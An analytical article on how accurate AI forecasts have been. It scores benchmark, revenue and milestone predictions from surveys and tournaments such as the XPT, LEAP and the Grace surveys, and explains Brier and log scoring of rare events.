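Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome. This suggests nearly perfect calibration, but the evidence is weak because forecasts on the same question were scored against the same result. All 149 ranges for RE-Bench, for example, depended on one number, so the table contains seven outcomes, not several hundred independent tests. If Cybench had finished at 60%, most of the ranges that missed would presumably have succeeded. The revenue result gives clearer reason for caution, since more than two in five people who gave a range missed an outcome only a year away.

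### Where the errors may have come from

Murphy's formula shows how much of the error was bias, but not what caused it. Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *7 COMPONENTS OF JUDGMENTAL FORECASTING SKILL*, go further by combining a decomposition of skill with the factors that limit a forecaster's judgment. Their first five components are roughly the terms of the lens model equation, split more finely, and the last two are Murphy's biases.

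| Component | Closest term in the earlier formulas | Possible example from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental predictability | Predictability (R_e) | SWE-bench Verified stopping near 81% |
| Fidelity of the information system | Predictability (R_e) | Outdated revenue figures |
| Match between environment and forecaster | Matching (G) | Expecting laboratories to hide high Cybench scores |
| Reliability of information acquisition | Consistency (R_s) | Misreading annualised revenue as the year's total |
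| Reliability of information processing | Consistency (R_s) | Forecasts described as naive guesses |
| Conditional bias | Murphy's second term | Forecasts spread slightly too widely |
| Unconditional bias | Murphy's third term | Forecasts 6.6 points too low on average |

The last two rows come from the calculation above. The examples in the first five rows are an interpretation of respondents' written reasons, mostly following Epoch AI's. Only a few dozen people gave reasons for their benchmark forecasts, and they may not resemble the other respondents. Their stated reasons may also differ from what influenced their forecasts.

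The error in the Cybench forecasts seems to come from both poor information and poor weighting of evidence. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points from an outdated record of 35%. Adding those 27 points to o1's 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. Epoch AI suspects that the rest arose because people gave too much weight to laboratories' reluctance to publish high hacking scores. Other respondents wrote that the benchmark was hard, without extrapolating from how fast scores had risen.

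The survey's revenue baseline of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from the survey's baseline. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the old figure could explain roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because respondents underestimated growth. Many wrote that they were extrapolating from revenue doubling or tripling each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

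Respondents might have narrowed that gap by making better use of the survey's own materials. These gave Anthropic's annualised revenue as $100 million in September 2023 and a projected $1 billion by the end of 2024. They also included OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue over all of 2025, which implied a higher annualised figure by December. A respondent who accepted that projection and answered $16 billion left less than $4.4 billion for Anthropic and xAI together. But a company's projection of its own growth deserves some suspicion, so discounting it was reasonable at the time.

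Misreading the question probably explains little of the revenue error. Of 33 written reasons, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. Eli Lifland points out that the survey's starting figures were already annualised, so anyone who multiplied them by a growth rate would have reached the same answer however they read the question. Misreading is easier to spot on RE-Bench. The survey's own estimates of the best possible result on each task average 1.82, and some people forecast higher scores, apparently without noticing the limit.

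Forecasters who were pessimistic about OSWorld thought its tasks required skill with images, which language models tended to lack. Models can do many of the tasks without using a graphical interface, but Epoch AI doubts that many people knew this at the time, so the error was due more to the information available than to how forecasters weighed it. For chemical and biological risk, the error looks more like one of weighting. A model could meet OpenAI's threshold either by helping an expert develop a novel threat or by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training. Respondents argued, probably correctly, that the first was unlikely, but they underestimated the second.

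Of the missed forecasts, the one for SWE-bench Verified is the hardest to blame on the forecasters. Respondents who expected nearly 90% argued that coding suited the new reasoning models, that laboratories were optimising for the benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly after the early stage. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and is slightly puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. In its own tests, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so higher scores seemed possible. The leading models may still have had particular weaknesses, or the result may have been chance. Faulty problems may also have held scores down, although Epoch AI doubts it. An outcome that surprises people who reasoned well suggests low environmental predictability, though one case can't establish that.

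The survey can't measure the two kinds of reliability because nobody answered the same question twice without new information in between. The organisers could measure them by repeating a few questions a week later and recording which figures each respondent had looked up. They could test the outdated-baseline explanation more easily, by giving half the respondents the latest revenue figures and the other half figures from four months earlier, then comparing the two medians.

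## Scoring probability forecasts of rare events

AI Digest's respondents gave probabilities for OpenAI raising three of its risk ratings. Scoring these forecasts requires a rule that turns a probability and a yes-or-no outcome into a penalty.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a forecast p and an outcome o, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the *Brier score* is (p − o)². The *logarithmic score*, written here as a penalty, is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. On both measures, a lower score means a better forecast.

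If OpenAI raised all three ratings, the survey's medians of 60%, 65% and 30% have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Without the disputed 30% question, the average falls to 0.14. (Yates and colleagues added up the squared errors for every possible answer in their study of share prices, so their scores aren't comparable with these.)

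The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports average Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model in its sample on ForecastBench, a test of many forecasting questions. These averages depend heavily on the questions, because anyone can get a low score on a set of near-certainties. A score on one set is therefore a poor guide to a score on another.

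Both rules reward honesty. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p can expect a Brier score of

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

She can't do anything about q(1 − q), and the other part is zero only when p equals q. The expected log penalty is also lowest when p equals q. But the rules treat confident mistakes very differently:

| Forecast for an event that happens | Brier score | Log penalty |
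|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes a 1% forecast from a 0.1% forecast. The log penalty does, but it is infinite if a forecaster gives 0% to an event that then happens, and no later forecasts can offset that.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them should happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) names both as components of the Brier score in its prompt to language models, but calls discrimination "resolution", a word forecasters also use for settling a question.

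An analyst can separate the two by grouping the questions on which a forecaster gave the same probability. The average Brier score is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar o_k - \bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

where group k contains n_k of the N questions, p_k is the probability stated for that group, ō_k is the share of its events that happened, and ō is the share over all questions. The opening sum is the cost of poor calibration, and the sum subtracted from it is the gain from discrimination. The last part is the score for stating the overall rate every time.

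Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, and 10 of the events happen.

| Forecasts | Events that happened | Calibration cost | Discrimination gain | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on all 100 | 10 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 30% on 20, 5% on 80 | 6 of 20, 4 of 80 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| 60% on 20, 20% on 80 | 6 of 20, 4 of 80 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.116 |

The forecaster in the bottom row knows which events are more likely, yet she scores worse than the forecaster in the top row, who knows only the overall rate. Her problem is easier to fix, because a client can halve her probabilities or, better, replace each one with how often events happened in the past when she gave that probability. The top-row forecaster gives every event a 10% chance, so no adjustment to that number can show which events are more likely.

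Good forecasters seem better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could do this 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

### The mathematical olympiad

The best-known test of probability forecasts about AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. The tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

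One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

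The superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84. The log penalties are 3.77 and 2.45, respectively. (These scores treat each group as one forecaster, so they aren't the averages of the members' own scores.) Both groups did badly, but the experts did less badly. The experts gave the event about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did (8.6/2.3), and the natural logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the log penalties, 1.32.

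Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on this question should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, while someone who had favoured the superforecasters by 4 to 1, because of their record on other subjects, should now trust the two about equally. If a lone forecaster had said 50%, the odds favouring that forecaster over the experts would rise by a factor of 5.8.

The 2.3% forecast may still have been reasonable in 2022, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 tries. People also remember this question because of how it turned out. If the superforecasters had given 2.3% to one event on each of 38 independent questions, and that probability had been correct every time, there would still be a 59% chance of at least one of those events happening. If AI had fallen just short in July 2025, the experts would have scored worse than the superforecasters, but by only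 0.007 on the Brier score. It would take about 17 misses like that to cancel the experts' advantage from one hit, or about 20 using the log penalty.

Other results besides the olympiad were also surprising. The tournament asked about the best scores on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a knowledge test) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). The percentages below are the probabilities each group gave to what happened. For a benchmark, this presumably means a score at least as high as the real one.

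| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the questions were independent. They weren't, because better language models helped with all four. If faster progress in language models was a single surprise, the evidence is closer to that of one typical question, or about 3 to 1. The correct ratio is somewhere between these figures, depending on how much the four benchmarks had in common in 2022.

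A set of questions on which AI did better than expected also favours whoever expected the most. Someone who gave every advance a 90% chance would score very well on these four questions, and her overconfidence would show only if the set included advances that didn't happen. On the evidence so far, the experts predicted the speed of AI progress better than the superforecasters, though it is hard to say by how much. Both groups expected slower progress than actually occurred.

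### How little rare events reveal

Suppose that events of some kind really happen 3% of the time. One forecaster says 3% on every question, and another says 1%. Each time an event happens, the odds that the 3% forecaster is the better one triple. Each time one doesn't, the odds shrink slightly, by a factor of 0.97/0.99, or 0.98. The average gain per question, on a logarithmic scale, is

$$0.03 \ln\frac{0.03}{0.01} + 0.97 \ln\frac{0.97}{0.99} \approx 0.0132$$

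For an observer who starts undecided, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes a total gain of ln 20, or 3.00. That requires about 230 independent questions on average, and even then the observer has about a 50% chance of reaching those odds. With 228 questions, seven events would put the odds at 24 to 1, but six would leave them at 8 to 1.

The same calculation for other pairs of forecasts shows how quickly the requirement grows as events become rarer:

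| True rate and correct forecast | Rival forecast | Questions needed for 20 to 1 | Events expected among them | Expected Brier difference per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 20 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 8.6% | 2.3% | 57 | 5 | 0.004 |
| 3% | 1% | 230 | 7 | 0.0004 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 2,300 | 7 | 0.000004 |

The number of events hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all the evidence for the higher forecast comes from events that happen. An analyst can wait for seven events when the forecasts concern a benchmark. Waiting for seven is unacceptable when the event is an AI system helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and after that many attacks, people would already know the risk was serious without the forecasts.

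A client who only compares average Brier scores will find it even harder to identify the better forecaster. The better forecaster's expected advantage is (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004 per question, but the difference between the two scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.0068, about 17 times as large. The expected advantage wouldn't reach two standard errors until about 1,160 questions. The gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench was 0.02, which is 50 times as large as this advantage.

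With 38 questions, as in the XPT, the comparison can easily favor the less accurate forecaster. If all 38 concerned independent events with a 3% chance, there would be a 31% chance that none happened. The likelihood ratio would then favor a forecaster who said 1% over one who correctly said 3% by about 2.2 to 1.

Adding questions also helps less when their outcomes are correlated. The formula for overlapping cues implies that if outcomes correlate at even 0.01, no number of questions can estimate the true rate more precisely than 100 independent ones would. Questions about AI disasters probably correlate more than that, since many depend on the same few models and the same safeguards.

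Skilled forecasters can be hard to tell apart even when the events aren't rare. Each season, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the platform's own scale, with a p-value of 0.935, so the result is almost no evidence about which team is better. The professionals' leads of between 11 and 20 points in three earlier seasons were statistically significant, but a lead of 8.9 points in late 2024 was not.

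A short track record is a poor guide to a forecaster's skill. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* followed people through forecasting competitions and found that traits measured by psychological tests helped to predict who would do well when little past performance was available. Past performance became the stronger predictor as more accumulated. Someone choosing among forecasters of rare AI events may never have a long enough record to judge them by, and may have to rely on how they reason and on their record with more common events.

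### Why forecasting "no change" scores well

A rule that gives every rare event a probability of zero requires no knowledge. If 3% of the events happen, its average Brier score is 0.0300. A forecaster who knows the rate exactly and always says 3% scores 0.0291, so her skill against the rule, measured with the skill score used for numerical forecasts, is only 0.03. A forecaster who overestimates the rate and always says 10% scores 0.0340, worse than the rule. In a batch where nothing happens, the rule gets a perfect score and everyone else looks overcautious.

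To do much better than the rule of always forecasting zero, a forecaster has to tell which questions are more likely to have events. If she could pick out a sixth of the questions, with all the events among them, and said 18% on those and zero on the rest, she would score about 0.025. That would take remarkable foresight but improve on the rule's score by only 0.005. Under the log score, however, the rule receives an infinite penalty the first time an event happens. The organiser's choice of score can therefore determine whether ignoring rare events looks sensible or disastrous.

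The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which involved unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly and so kept to their trends.

*Long range subjective probability* discusses Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, a study of political experts' forecasts one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat extrapolation from base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. They also struggled to beat experts from other fields. According to the paper, however, reviewers exaggerated the failure, and Tetlock never showed that experts were no better than chance.

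This may not carry over well to AI. The XPT comparison pooled questions about nuclear weapons, bioweapons, energy and AI, and a no-change forecast is most accurate where little changes. On AI Digest's benchmarks, it did far worse than respondents' medians. It would also have ruled out an AI system winning gold at the olympiad, since none had done so before.

Extending a trend is the stronger baseline to compare with experts on AI questions, but the forecast depends on which trend the analyst chooses. By 2022 AI systems had won no gold medals, and extending that record gives no gold in 2025. Extending the rising scores on mathematics benchmarks might have given a much higher probability, but the analyst would first have had to decide what score corresponds to a gold medal. That decision takes expert judgment, so a trend rule for an event that has never happened isn't really an alternative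 to asking experts.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

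The near-tie conceals differences that may have offset each other. The experts came closer on AI, but the superforecasters came closer on climate technology:

| | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

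In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. AI moved faster than either group expected, which made the experts look better, while climate technology moved more slowly, which made them look worse. Experts may be more hopeful, or more alarmed, about the technology they study. If so, their better result on AI came partly from AI happening to progress quickly, and not entirely from their knowledge. But the AI experts and the climate experts were different people, and two fields are too few to establish a general tendency.

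The AI experts also expected faster progress on questions that have not resolved. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they generally gave somewhat earlier dates for AI capabilities than the other participants did, and that participants agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about the risks.

### What medians gain and lose

The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Choosing experts over superforecasters, or the reverse, made far less difference. There was weak evidence that the medians, unlike individual forecasts, beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

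The average of several forecasters' Brier scores always equals the Brier score of their mean forecast plus the variance of their forecasts, so the mean forecast can't score worse than the forecasters do on average. The median has no such guarantee, and the difference matters for rare events. If five people give an event 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 30% and it happens, the median forecast gets a Brier score of 0.94, which is worse than the five forecasters' average of 0.84.

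| Brier score | Event doesn't happen | Event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five people's scores | 0.020 | 0.836 |
| Their mean forecast, 9.2% | 0.008 | 0.824 |
| Their median forecast, 3% | 0.001 | 0.941 |

The median is little affected by a worried minority, so it does best when the event doesn't happen and worse than the typical individual when it does. Some of the benefit of medians on yes-or-no questions about unlikely events may therefore come from the fact that most of those events didn't occur, which is also why the no-change rule succeeds. A client who is worried about the exceptions should ask to see the whole spread of forecasts and find out why the person at 30% disagrees.

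### Getting better small numbers

The scoring rule gives forecasters little reason to take care over small probabilities. If the true chance is 1% and someone says 0.01%, her expected Brier score rises by only 0.0001. Her expected log penalty rises by 0.036, which is at least noticeable over a long series. The answer format can also lose information. If a form accepts only whole percentages, someone who believes the risk is 1 in 5,000 must enter either 0% or 1%, and 1% is 50 times too high. Asking for odds avoids this, although it doesn't make the belief more accurate.

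Forecasters can also break the event into steps. If a disaster requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, its probability is about 3%. The separate steps aren't rare, so a forecaster can practise on similar ones and an analyst can check her calibration. But small errors multiply, so the answer falls to 1% if she puts each step at 40% and rises to 8% if she puts each at 60%. She may also forget other routes to disaster, which would make her estimate too low however well she judges each step. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the XPT results, it listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work, so the problem was still open.

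### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views about the rest of the century to trust. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for a new generation of forecasting tournaments, had argued that debates about such risks tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists in the XPT were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of argument hardly changed either group's views.

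The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others about various risks by 2100. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of these risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

These results aren't strong evidence that accuracy and risk beliefs are unrelated, because thirty-eight questions measure each person's accuracy with a lot of noise, and noise shrinks correlations. If the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.25, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.15, roughly the smallest that would be statistically significant with 169 people. The study could easily have missed a modest link but probably would have detected a very strong one, so the results do count against claims that good forecasters clearly favor one side.

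More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI experts, only five of whom answered, gave it 9%. The odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of nine if he affirms it, and towards the superforecasters by a factor of 1.09 if he doesn't.

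## Other forecasts since 2016, and dates that cannot yet be checked

People who write about AI risk often say that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, as Grey and Segerie (2025) do in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Both groups in the XPT underestimated AI progress. AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI revenue and performance on hacking problems, but overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Other forecasts since 2016 suggest that raising every expert forecast would often make predictions of benchmark scores more accurate, but would sometimes make other predictions less accurate.

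### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, later appeared in the XPT. The third tested whether models could recognise what was happening in videos, and the fourth tested whether they could classify images altered to fool them.

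| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The prizes were small, averaging about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software sometimes limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. The score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

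The size of the error on MATH depended on the day the question closed. Forecasters had predicted a score of 12.7%, and that day a model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been nearly twice the true score, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts of the MATH and MMLU results for June 2023. The MATH result was slightly below his median forecast and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median for that benchmark, but both were well within his range. Metaculus's forecasts were similar, but Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

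The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel made a similar mistake on a newer benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

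According to a note below the institute's post, that score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. A 95% confidence interval for five successes in 15 attempts runs from about 15% to 58%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the miss, but the same model might have scored 20% on another set. Because the question is about a record, it also can't resolve below 33% now, even if every model does worse on later problems. Any question about a record favours higher forecasts in this way.

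LEAP's eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, collected forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months left in the year, this exceeded the public's median and nearly reached the other two.

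These short-range forecasts were defensible. A horizon of 1.5 hours that doubled every 196 days, the long-run pace METR had found for its 50% horizon, would reach 3.7 hours by the end of the year. The panel's longer forecasts are harder to explain, because the same pace would bring the 80% horizon to eight hours in about August 2027, while the median superforecaster expected that in 2028 and the median expert in 2030. Many of them apparently expected progress to slow soon.

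### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts an AI company that automates its own programming and goes on to build superintelligence during 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace depicted, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

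| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

The 65% figure depends on how the authors weighted the predictions. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative. Averaging over the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Grades also depend on which forecast the grader compares against. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

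All the overall figures show slower progress than the scenario predicted, although revenue grew faster. The scenario predicted much faster progress than most experts expected, so its overestimate is weak evidence about the typical expert's accuracy.

METR's trial of AI coding tools is a better counterexample because its forecasters were more varied. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks between February and June 2025. The tasks were on large, mature projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

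| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

Both groups of experts got the direction of AI's effect wrong, even though they had a detailed description of the study and could earn at least $50 for an accurate answer. The developers also got it wrong, even after doing the work. Yet the developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. A study that measured only this correlation, called achievement, would have missed their mistake about AI.

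METR (2026) later revised its view of how much AI helps developers. It began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI tools probably helped more in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say how much more.

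The second trial doesn't make the experts' forecasts right, because they were predicting the result of the first trial, which METR hasn't withdrawn. The experts may, though, have expected a benefit in the spring of 2025 that arrived later. The AI Futures Project gives a similar account of its own mistake. It wrote *AI 2027* before METR's first trial came out and overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research.

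The trial's experts were also judging how useful existing tools were in a difficult setting, whereas Steinhardt's forecasters were predicting how fast models would improve. Someone could easily underestimate future benchmark scores while overestimating how much current tools help a programmer. Becker and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to smaller projects or to people working on unfamiliar code.

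### How the grading changes the verdict

A forecast about a milestone can look too early or too late depending on who decides when AI reached it. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers replied, 21% of those contacted.

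In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander graded the milestones in 2023, a task he called hard and subjective. He counted six that AI reached before the researchers' median date and six that it reached later or had missed so far. By that count, the researchers were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic.

Two of the six early milestones are doubtful: transcribing speech in varied accents as well as a human, and building a 3D model of a scene from a video. Alexander's table of the 2016 forecasts marks both as achieved, but the table in the same article for a 2022 repeat of the survey marks both as not achieved. Without them, the count is four early and six late, and the researchers look slightly too optimistic.

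The 2022 survey's forecasts appear much less accurate, but Alexander graded them in 2023, and none of the new median dates was earlier than 2024. He counted nine milestones that had arrived before their median dates, and none could yet have been late. A fairer count will be possible at the end of 2027, when 22 of the 32 median dates will have passed.

Other evidence against the 2022 respondents' accuracy doesn't depend on that count. They gave future dates for three milestones that AI had already reached, including winning at poker, which the program Pluribus had done in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five more that they had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones correlated only weakly with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

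Disputes over grading matter less when a forecast is far off. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and the 2022 respondents expected it in 2037. In January 2026 the forecaster behind the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year. By the summer, after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that her prediction had failed, but on closer inspection she found the case ambiguous. However that case is graded, the 2066 forecast was probably decades too late.

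### Which misses people hear about

The first round of Steinhardt's contest, the XPT, AI Digest's survey and LEAP's programming question together included 13 forecasts of benchmark scores, and 11 were too low. This is decent evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate benchmark scores, but it is weaker than 11 independent misses would be, because the same few models raised several of the scores and two of the benchmarks appear twice.

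The choice of benchmarks also makes underestimates more likely. Organisers have little reason to ask about a benchmark that models have nearly solved, or one that nobody is working on. They tend to choose hard, prominent ones with low scores, which laboratories are also keen to improve. Progress on a typical benchmark would probably surprise forecasters less often.

Benchmark records can rise but not fall, so a forecast made when the record is low can be too low by much more than it can be too high. When the MATH record stood at 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high, but it could be 87.3 points too low. Even if forecasters were too high as often as too low, nearly all the largest misses would be underestimates. Small overestimates, such as a forecast that was four points too high on altered images, attract little attention.

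Complete records avoid some of this selection. The State of AI Report, an annual review produced by an investment firm, grades all its predictions. It counts 33 of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. However, the firm grades itself, and the hit rate depends on how difficult the predictions were. The hit rate also doesn't show whether the misses were too bold or too cautious.

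### How the wording changes the date of general AI

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AI will match humans at everything by 2047, but a client can check whether asking the question differently changes the answer. If the answer shifts by decades, the respondents probably had no settled view.

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways in their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury.

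If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Respondents put it much later in all three surveys:

| Survey | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know what caused the 69-year gap between its forecasts for tasks and occupations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents also considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before they forecast the automation of all occupations. Some may have thought of adoption despite the instructions, an easy mistake with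 only a few minutes for the question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for RAND, when they say that full automation requires economic deployment.

The answer format also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Respondents using the first format put the 50% chance 17 years away, and those using the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and the published date of 2047 partly reflects that choice.

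LEAP's question in 2026 instead defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

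Panellists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. Their median years were 2050 and 2047, respectively.

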